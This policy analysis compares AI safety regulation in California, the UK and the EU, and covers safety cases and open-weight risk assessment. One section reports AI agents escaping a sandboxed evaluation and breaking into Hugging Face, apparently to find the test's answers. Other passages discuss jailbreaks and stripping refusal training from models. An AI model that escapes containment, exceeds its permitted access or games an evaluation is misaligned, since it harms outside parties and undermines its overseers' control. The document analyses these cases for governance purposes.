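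## California: holding developers to the frameworks they write

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes a developer's own safety policy enforceable in court. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer must write down which risks it will accept and justify them to the AI Office. SB 53 requires the developer to explain how it assesses and manages risk, but does not require a limit on acceptable risk or assign any official to approve one.

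### Who has to report, and what

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

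| Duty | Who has it | Deadline | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Review at least once a year | The public |
| Basic release report (intended uses, restrictions) | All frontier developers | By the day of release | The public |
| Summary of risk assessments in the release report | Large developers | By the day of release | The public |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
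| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |

A large developer's framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, and the review of safeguards before a model is released or used extensively in-house. The developer must publish the framework and follow it. It may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could apparently loosen a rule and release a model before explaining the change.

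The release report summarises the risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report. The law sets no minimum for outside testing, so a developer that used no outside evaluators only has to disclose that. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and keep the original for five years.

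Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt, so a developer does not break the law merely because an honest risk estimate turns out to be wrong.

A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the law sets no penalty for violating them.

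### A definition of catastrophe without a limit on risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

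The cyber part of this definition is narrower than the concern that led Washington to suspend Fable 5. If a criminal directs a model through each step of an attack, the model arguably has human oversight, and the damage may not count under the definition, however large it is.

The law also sets part of the baseline for marginal risk. A developer can disregard information only if the public could already get it in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the law's term for a general-purpose AI model). It can therefore cite a textbook but not a competitor's chatbot. This limits how much risk can build up over a series of releases.

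The numbers in the definition describe the size of a harm, but the law sets no limit on how likely that harm may be. Suppose one developer estimates a yearly chance of 1 in 50 that its model will cause a billion-dollar incident, and another estimates 1 in 50,000. Both can release their models under SB 53 if they follow their frameworks and describe their assessments honestly.

### What OpenAI's framework commits it to

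OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53. The document also serves as the public summary of the framework OpenAI keeps under the EU's Code. The Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI approved GPT-6 Astra, remains a separate policy.

The severe harms in the governance framework include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework covers only much larger disasters, starting at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's figure of 50 counts only deaths, while California also counts serious injuries. However, OpenAI gives its figure as one example within a broader definition.

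OpenAI uses a "holistic" process to decide whether a model's capabilities create a risk of severe harm, and a "holistic judgment" of the evidence to decide whether the model has reached a threshold. It sorts cyber, weapons and loss-of-control capabilities into three tiers each, and the top cyber tier closely matches the Preparedness Framework's Critical level. If the residual risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further safeguards that "sufficiently minimize risk". This wording, like the Preparedness Framework's, leaves the judgement to OpenAI.

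SB 53 makes the whole document binding, but some commitments are much easier to enforce than others. OpenAI says it tests covered models before deployment against performance levels set in advance, and documents why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. The attorney general could check its records to see whether it did these things. But OpenAI "may" seek advice from outside experts, so it could consult nobody and still comply. A promise of "appropriate" safety margins is enforceable in principle, but the state would have to prove that a particular margin was too small.

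OpenAI's strictest promise, to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, appears in the Preparedness Framework but not in the governance framework. The attorney general could argue that the two policies form a single framework, because OpenAI writes that they "together describe" its practices. The state could also treat a broken promise to halt as a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. Either argument would be harder to win than a claim based on a rule in the governance framework.

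### Whether vague promises are safer for the developer

OpenAI's loose wording is common in the industry. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who oversees the work. For each company and criterion, the researchers recorded a score, the relevant quotations and their reasoning.

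Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the group's best practices would have scored 54%. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and their plans for preventing loss of control were also very weak. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which is the part of the decision that SB 53 leaves open.

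These scores measure documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes. The researchers acknowledge that scoring was partly subjective, and their standard comes from industries with decades more experience. They also scored the frameworks before SB 53 took effect, so newer ones may do better. The scores are still good evidence of what outsiders can hold a company to, because outsiders have to rely on the published text. The researchers found it hard to tell from the frameworks whether a company had kept its commitments, and they note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53.

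This uncertainty can leave a developer that makes a vague promise at less legal risk than one that makes a precise promise, even if its model is less well protected. Suppose developer A promises not to release a model to the public if a skilled team can find a universal jailbreak in under 40 hours, while developer B promises "appropriate" safeguards. A then releases a model that testers jailbroke in 35 hours, and B releases an equally capable one that they jailbroke in 5. The attorney general can use the test report to prove that A broke its promise. To prove that B did, the state needs experts to testify that safeguards that failed in 5 hours were not appropriate, and B can find other experts who disagree.

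A vague framework has only a limited advantage for a developer. Leaving out the developer's thresholds is itself a violation of the law, and EU signatories have to define measurable tiers anyway. A precise promise also protects a developer that keeps it, because the developer can use the test report to show that it did what it said. If a company promised only "robust" safeguards, a judge would have to decide after an accident what the word should have meant. Penalties are at most $1 million per violation, so these advantages may have little influence on a large company.

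Legislators could give developers less reason to write vague frameworks by requiring each framework to include at least one measurable condition for release, with the developer choosing the figure. Limits would still differ between developers, but a developer could no longer avoid liability by not setting one.

### Checking what developers report

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the think tank Carnegie Endowment with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the thinking behind SB 53. Because companies have much of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify their claims. The report treats California's early choices as decisive, especially which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. It recommends that the state strengthen its system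 for evaluating models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports, but it has no power under the law to test a model or demand a developer's full results, both of which the EU's AI Office can do. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft required annual outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no such requirement. Those audits would have checked whether developers followed their own protocols, so a developer with a lax protocol could still have passed.

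Employees are another source of information. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation, but the legislature removed contractors from these protections. A contractor hired to attack a model's safeguards may therefore find a serious weakness but have less protection for reporting it.

New York's legislature initially went further than California. The RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025, would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Unreasonable" is as open to interpretation as "appropriate", but a court would have applied the ban regardless of the developer's framework, so a company could not have defended a dangerous release by showing that it had followed its own lax rules. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments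 that brought it close to SB 53 and appear to have removed the ban. The Carnegie report lists New York and Illinois among the states with similar frameworks.

### The Hugging Face break-in

SB 53's first major test involved models that OpenAI had not released. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, for roughly two and a half days. The agents, which were supposed to be confined to an isolated environment for a cybersecurity evaluation, accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face believes they were looking for answers to the evaluation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

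OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, but SB 53 did not require it to. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the break-in fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps explain why. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, and damage to property counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. One category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Officials might have argued that the agents met this description, but the developer judges this first, when it decides whether to file a report.

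On 21 August OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Under the proposal, developers would have to watch for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face but apparently not agents that took over only the developer's own systems, although OpenAI also asked for stronger security requirements throughout development.

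### California's suit

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two general laws, but not SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other concerns public nuisances, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the state's argument that OpenAI's technology may be new but the prohibitions on deceiving and harming the public are not.

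The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices. The company had said it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but according to the complaint, it broke its own internal policies and, weeks before the attack, overlooked signs that agents had escaped. It learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

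In its nuisance claim, the state argues that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, and that the next escape could harm anyone who relies on an internet-connected system.

California is asking for a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. It also seeks any profits from the alleged violations and penalties of up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The maximum penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. For the two defendants together, it would be $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents, and $5 billion if it counted each of a million misled customers.

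Responding in the press, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI has published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards.

### Judging safeguards after they fail

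The break-in proves that OpenAI's containment failed, but containment can fail even when a developer is careful. A court therefore has to consider what OpenAI knew beforehand and what better protection would have cost. In negligence cases, American judges often treat a precaution as necessary if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. In nuisance cases, courts apply different tests but similarly weigh harm against usefulness.

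Suppose that cutting the test environment off from the internet completely would have cost OpenAI $2 million in delays, and that an escape would cause $50 million of harm on average. Isolation would then have been worthwhile if the chance of an escape was above 4%. OpenAI might honestly have put the chance at 1%, and the July attack alone would not prove that estimate unreasonable. But if agents had already escaped in the preceding weeks, as the state alleges, the estimate would be very hard to defend. The evidence about those weeks therefore matters more than the damage to Hugging Face in judging whether OpenAI took enough care.

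The state's criticism that OpenAI removes protections while it experiments is weaker, because developers have to remove them to measure a model's underlying capability. If a court treated the removal itself as careless, it would penalise the tests that regulators rely on. The better criticism is that OpenAI ran models without protections in an environment that could not contain them.

OpenAI's reply that every lab has the same problem could help or hurt its case. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon after the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that OpenAI's containment was not unusually poor. But a whole industry can be careless, and a well-known problem is easier to foresee. OpenAI may do better by arguing that an attack that accessed five datasets at one company did not interfere with a right shared by the public. The state would then have to rely on the other incidents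 and the risk of worse ones.

The deception claim requires less judgement about risk, because a court can compare OpenAI's statements with its conduct. For example, the OpenAI governance framework describes model execution as "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning models run in isolation with limited outgoing connections. If that wording was in force in July, the state could compare it with the actual test environment. OpenAI could answer that the restrictions existed and its agents broke through them. The gap between 27 and 80 incidents may be less damaging than it looks if the undisclosed ones were trivial. The court would therefore need to know what OpenAI counted as losing control.

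Obeying SB 53 would not be a complete defence. The law preserves duties under other laws, and the legislature found that safety will partly depend on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. That finding creates no penalty, but it makes it harder to argue that developers owe the public nothing beyond reports. If California wins, the judge may have to specify how OpenAI must isolate and monitor its tests. The order would then set a required level of care for OpenAI, which SB 53 does not do for any developer.

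## The United Kingdom: testing by agreement and the dispute over legal powers

Unlike California and the EU, the United Kingdom has no law on the safety of frontier models. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra before release, but only because the developers agreed. AISI cannot demand a model or stop a release. In November 2026 a parliamentary committee called for legislation, and in December the government rejected compulsory testing because it feared losing access to models built abroad.

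### What AISI can and cannot do

The government founded AISI in 2023, and developers agreed at a summit that November to let it test their models before release. But Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 a committee of MPs found AISI had been unable to access some developers' models. The committee asked the next government to identify any developers that had refused.

Access later improved. The technology minister Kanishka Narayan said in a parliamentary answer that AISI had tested more than 30 models by April 2026 (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). He said AISI's job was to build evidence for the government and suggest better safeguards to companies. The government believed that regulators should oversee the vast majority of AI systems "at the point of use", so a financial regulator, for example, would supervise how a bank uses AI.

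That approach works less well when the danger comes from someone outside any regulated business. The financial regulator can tell a bank to improve its defences, but it has no say over the model a criminal uses to attack the bank. In the Substack post *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, oliritchie argues similarly for rules on the models themselves and points out that AISI cannot compel a developer to act on a risk it finds.

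In a House of Lords exchange transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said that AISI had found ways around the guardrails of Fable 5 and Mythos before their public launch, including some that could expose instructions for making dangerous substances. The peer said that Anthropic had released the model anyway, and that AISI should have the power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models beforehand. Under British law, only Anthropic had to decide whether these bypasses mattered, although, as with the Amazon report, a bypass does not by itself prove that a release was wrong.

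### Washington's request

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also reportedly helped limit the GPT-5.6 preview. Kelly adds that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. Neither company had confirmed the request when the article appeared.

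A senior US official told Politico that these were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". AISI had tested several American models before their launch that year, so the policy may have concerned only who tested first. The official did not give a security reason, but Mythos had reportedly found flaws in classified US systems, and officials might plausibly want to fix such flaws before another government, even an ally, could use an unguarded model to find them.

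If US agencies test a model first, AISI may not have time to test it before release. Suppose a developer has a model ready six weeks before launch, and US agencies take the 30 days that the June executive order allows them. AISI then has 12 days, or about eight working days, while Charnock and colleagues recommend at least 20 for even the shallowest level of access. If the model is ready only 30 days before launch, AISI has no time to test it before release. It can use the model afterwards through an ordinary customer account, but it still needs the developer's help to get a version without safeguards.

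On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the US administration had reversed the request, so developers could again give AISI early access without displeasing the administration. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times, gives no reason for the reversal and includes no comment from the administration or the companies.

AISI's access therefore depends on the consent of both the developer and the US government, and either can withdraw it without explanation. If either did, outsiders would also lose evidence, because AISI publishes results on American models and CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November.

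A British statute would solve only part of this problem. Parliament could require developers to submit a model before offering it in Britain, which would strengthen AISI's position with the companies. But if the US government objected, a company could leave the British market rather than comply. The US government can also restrict access by order. Its June order on Fable 5 required a licence before any foreign national could use the model, which, as written, included AISI's British testers.

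### The gaps the committee found

Pressure for legislation had been growing since the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan in a letter of 4 September whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a single regulator able to enforce it (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026).

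*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, makes the most detailed case for new powers over frontier models. The committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, praises AISI's work but notes that AISI "is not a regulator". It argues that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when public and company assessments differ.

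The committee lists ten gaps in the UK's framework, five of which directly concern release decisions. The table pairs each of these five with an example from recent releases, though the committee did not supply the examples.

| Gap | Position in Britain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Each developer sets its own limit | OpenAI's standard for Astra, "sufficiently minimize", has no number attached |
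| No statutory access to models | AISI tests by agreement | Washington asked developers to hold models back from AISI |
| No independent verification of safety claims | AISI can check a claim if the developer cooperates | Anthropic has not said how many attempts lie behind its "over 99%" block rate |
| No safety evidence required before release | Developers choose what to show and when | OpenAI published only a summary of its Safeguards Report on Astra |
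| No power to restrict or halt deployment | AISI advises and the developer decides | Fable 5 went on sale after AISI had found a jailbreak |

On the first gap, the committee says that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament", informed by research. The EU's Code and California's law leave those decisions to developers.

Closing one gap without the others could achieve little. If AISI had a right to test models but no power to act, it could document a danger more thoroughly but could not stop the release. A power to stop releases without a definition of acceptable risk would resemble the US order against Fable 5, where officials never explained what Anthropic had to fix. A numerical limit would have little effect if developers supplied all the estimates and nobody checked them.

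The committee proposes five approaches, all of which it thinks may be necessary: legislation on known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm, and an international convention on AI safety. The duty to prevent harm could matter most for releases because, unlike California's rule that developers follow their own frameworks, it would apply whatever the developer had promised. However, a court or regulator would have to work out what the duty required in each case.

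The other gaps concern internal use and containment, incident reporting, liability, whistleblowers, and irreversible releases, which include open-weight models.

### Safety cases and the burden of proof

Safety cases, which OpenAI adopted in November 2026, are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. British industry has long used them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace their formal introduction to the UK's nuclear industry in 1965. Regulations from 1992 require a safety case for offshore installations such as oil rigs. AISI made safety cases for AI a research topic in 2024.

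A test report records a test's results, while a safety case also has to explain why those results support the claim of safety and which assumptions the explanation relies on. Because the claim concerns a particular use, a developer that offers one model to vetted partners and then to the public needs a separate argument for each release.

In Britain, "acceptably safe" usually means that risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The organisation responsible for the risk must keep reducing it until a further reduction would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. This is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit test.

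In the earlier invented example, isolating a test environment was worthwhile once the chance of an escape exceeded 4%. If a cost is grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds five times the benefit, the developer would have to isolate the environment once the chance exceeded 0.8%. A developer who honestly put the chance at 1% could skip the precaution under an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits but not under ALARP. The multiple of five is also invented, and choosing a real one would be another judgement.

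ALARP alone does not determine whether the remaining risk is tolerable, because a developer could adopt every reasonable safeguard and still have a very dangerous product. The UK's nuclear regulator therefore combines the principle with an upper limit, a one-in-10,000 risk of death per plant-year. AI has no such limit, which is the first gap on the committee's list.

The principle is also harder to apply to the largest possible harms. Feakins and colleagues note that even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe seems to carry infinite weight in a risk assessment, and they suggest ALARP as a way to avoid this problem. But no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm, so ALARP helps only if someone first gives the harm a finite value or decides what probability is tolerable.

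Safety cases put the burden of proof on the organisation that creates the risk. Similarly, under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer accused of doing too little has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. AI developers in Britain have no comparable burden before a release. If AISI has a model for only a week, the developer can still release it, whatever AISI finds. If safety cases were compulsory, the developer would have to explain why a week of testing was enough, and the regulator could refuse permission without proving that the model was dangerous.

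Under such a rule, a regulator might demand unbreakable safeguards, as US officials reportedly did for Fable 5. ALARP offers some protection against this because it allows some risk to remain. The developer has to show which further safeguards it considered and why they were not worth their cost.

### A safety case for a model behind classifiers

In this invented safety case, a developer wants to offer a model to the public through an interface protected by classifiers. The developer claims that the release will cause, on average, fewer than one extra serious cyberattack in the next year.

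| Premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The model raises a malicious user's chance of success by at most two percentage points | Tests with safeguards off, with professional elicitation |
| 2. At most 1,000 malicious users will try | Misuse of the developer's earlier models, expert estimates |
| 3. At most 2% of them will get past the safeguards in normal conditions | Red-teaming, records of bans |
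| 4. Universal jailbreaks will work for at most 10 days in the year **(weakest premise)** | Past response times, drills, rewards for people who report jailbreaks |

The argument adds the attacks expected in two periods. For 355 days, 2% of the malicious users get through, which adds about 0.39 attacks. For the other 10 days, all of them get through, which adds about 0.55. The total is 0.94, just under one, so the claim narrowly holds. If the period in which all of them get through lasted 12 days, the total would exceed one, and at 30 days it would reach about two.

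Premise 4 is the weakest because its evidence comes only from jailbreaks that the developer knows about. If attackers find a jailbreak and keep it secret, it may work for months without appearing in the records. Given AISI's results on GPT-5.6, the developer cannot assume there will be no such jailbreaks. Premise 2 is also largely guesswork, but the developer can correct it as it learns how many people misuse the model.

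The developer could strengthen premise 4 by keeping users' conversations for a few months, so that when it discovers a new jailbreak, it can search them to see how long attackers have been using it. It could also rely less on the premise by restricting the riskiest cyber functions to vetted users. Under ALARP, a developer that chose not to do this would have to show that the cost of vetting was grossly disproportionate to the risk it removed. Showing that its total was already below one would not be enough.

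### What AI safety cases leave out

Feakins and colleagues, who work on system safety and law at the University of York, argue that AI developers and researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Their main objection is that published AI safety cases mostly concern the decision to deploy a finished model, whereas in older industries a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. The AI cases base the claim that a model is safe on tests that revealed no unacceptable danger, and contain little about whether the developer made careful choices while building it.

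The paper compares this with aircraft engines. Engineers test how a bird strike affects an engine, but the test is only one part of the argument that the engine is safe. Engines are safe because engineers make decisions throughout the design to reduce the chance of harm.

The invented case above has this weakness because all four premises concern a finished model. Safety engineers try to remove a hazard before containing it, so they would first ask whether the developer could have filtered dangerous material out of the training data. If it could have done so cheaply, the classifiers might not count as reducing the risk as far as reasonably practicable, however well they performed.

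A second criticism is that some AI safety cases present evidence for a claim without an argument connecting the two. The paper's example comes from a framework by AISI researchers, in which evidence directly supports the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Suppose the evidence is that a model failed every hacking task. That claim follows only if the tasks resemble real attacks and the testers drew out the model's full ability.

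Feakins and colleagues also ask who decides which harms count. Some AI safety cases consider only catastrophes that kill thousands of people or cost billions of dollars, so a developer could make a sound argument about catastrophe without addressing whether its model helps criminals shut down one hospital. They warn too of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. This risk is especially high when a developer writes its case in the last weeks before a launch, because by then it has strong commercial reasons to conclude that the model is safe to release.

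The criticism about timing is persuasive, but the comparison with engines is limited because engineers understand fairly well why an engine part fails, while developers often discover a model's abilities only by testing it. The paper accepts that many quantitative methods from older industries may not transfer to such uncertain systems. In its example of managing residual risk, a developer takes a model that has learned about dangerous weapons from its training data, trains it to refuse harmful requests, and then adds another kind of safety training. The example does not estimate how much weapons risk remains or how much would be acceptable.

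### Why the government rejected compulsory testing

For much of the autumn, the government did not commit to a particular approach. Narayan (2026), by then minister for AI, wrote to the business committee's chair, Liam Byrne, on 23 September that "the full range of potential interventions" was under consideration. Breese (2026) wrote in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the country needed a new conversation about AI. He quoted a letter in which AISI warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development (Byrne, 2026, in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

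On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests of advanced models, as Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports. He told the BBC that it would be "counterproductive" to take a legal step that led to losing access to frontier models. He said that the best models come first from the United States and later from China, and that "this is not something any one country could pass a law for" (Faisal, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, 2026). He also defended Britain's reliance on sector-by-sector oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026).

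The fear of losing access is reasonable. A developer that had to wait for a British test could launch elsewhere first, leaving British companies to compete without the newest tools. Britain's defenders might also get them later than foreign attackers. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder. A compulsory regime could make AISI's tests worse, because developers have given it lists of known weaknesses and versions of models without safeguards, and they might share less with a body that could use the results to block a product. Parliament could reduce that problem by giving the power to stop releases to a separate regulator, though developers would know that AISI's findings might reach it.

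Reynolds's argument is weaker as a prediction of what developers would do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's Code, which normally requires independent outside testing, and the European Commission can order a recall. The EU's experience suggests that companies will accept some legal oversight to keep their customers, although a developer would lose more by leaving the EU than by leaving Britain, which is a much smaller market. A British law could make compliance cheaper by accepting tests done for the EU or the United States.

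The lack of a law has not protected British access either. For reasons unrelated to British legislation, an American order cut off access to Fable 5 for users everywhere in June, and an American request kept new models from AISI in September.

The day before Reynolds spoke, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had asked AI companies for testing before release and called for crisis hotlines with China. She warned that flaws found by AI would drive a period of broad cyber disruption, and told the Doha Forum that "Released models cannot be recalled" (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). The statement about recall is literally true only of models that people can download, since Anthropic shut down Fable 5, a hosted model, within hours. But withdrawing a hosted model cannot undo attacks it has already made possible, so her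 case for testing first applies to both kinds.

She made her request to the companies, which could meet it without a new law. She and Reynolds may therefore agree that testing before release is desirable and differ, if at all, on what should happen when a developer refuses. The committee argues that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee a test, while Reynolds argues that a British law might cause the country to lose access to the model as well as the test.

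If Reynolds is right that no single country can regulate these models, the case for an international agreement is stronger. The committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure a convention on AI safety. A convention that included the United States could commit it to letting allies test models before release, and would be harder to reverse than the informal permission the US government restored in October.

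## Open-weight models: assessing a release that cannot be withdrawn

Anthropic could shut down Claude Fable 5 within hours because people reached it only through hosted services. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot do this, because anyone who has downloaded them keeps a working copy. The decision to publish is therefore the last one a developer or regulator can make about the model itself, and it has to account for how other people might modify and use the model for years afterwards.

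### What the assessment has to cover

A downloaded copy of an open-weight model runs without the developer's classifiers, monitoring and bans, and its refusal training is cheap to remove. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of removing it from one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. An assessor should therefore assume that anyone who can run an open-weight model can use its underlying capability.

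Even if only experts can remove a model's safeguards, novices can download the modified model once a skilled team has published it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts users into four groups, from ordinary people with off-the-shelf tools to organisations with resources like a developer's, and points out that the groups interact in this way.

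Hardware is a more durable obstacle. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. That is about seven times as many as Llama 3.1 405B, which already needed very expensive hardware. For models of this size, Tse and colleagues expect the risk to be concentrated among well-resourced attackers. But attackers can also rent computing power, and its price may fall a long way over the years the weights remain available.

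Those later years can change the estimate considerably. Suppose an open-weight model adds 20 serious attacks in its first year, and the number halves every year as newer models overtake it and defenders adapt. The total over the model's life is 40. If someone finds a way after the first year to make the model twice as useful to attackers, the total rises to 60. The developer of a hosted model could respond to such a discovery, but if the developer of an open-weight model publishes a safer version, attackers have no reason to switch to it.

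### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it made a more dangerous version of the model to test. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but a determined attacker would use a modified version.

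OpenAI trained its modified version of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and the model almost never refused requests. The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They left out self-improvement, the third area OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from dangerous in that area. OpenAI did not publish the modified weights.

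To assess how dangerous the modified model was, the researchers compared it with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its High threshold in both areas. To assess how much it added to models people already had, they compared it with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Modified gpt-oss compared with | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
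| OpenAI o3 | One point ahead on one of four internal tests and behind on the rest; about level on outside tests | Behind on every test |
| Other open-weight models | Level or slightly ahead on most tests, clearly ahead on one | Not compared |
| Human experts | Ahead on long written answers about biological threats, behind at finding errors in laboratory protocols | No human baseline; solved none of the simulated networks without hints |

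On the written-answer test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified one beat the human experts. A developer that tested only the released version would have missed this ability.

In cybersecurity, extra training made little difference, because the model mostly failed through poor time management and clumsy use of tools. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but on a live network so many failures would probably give the attacker away.

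OpenAI had also roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss. This seems to have had little effect, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without the reduction. More thorough filtering may work better, though Tse and colleagues warn that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available but would not significantly advance it. The findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights. The paper leaves the final judgement to OpenAI's wider review and gives no figure for how much added capability would have been too much.

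### What a worst-case test can miss

A test like this shows the most dangerous version that one team could make in the time it had, and someone else may make a more dangerous one. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and contained no real zero-day flaws, and that their model used fairly simple tools. An attacker in 2027 will have better tools and a published model to practise on.

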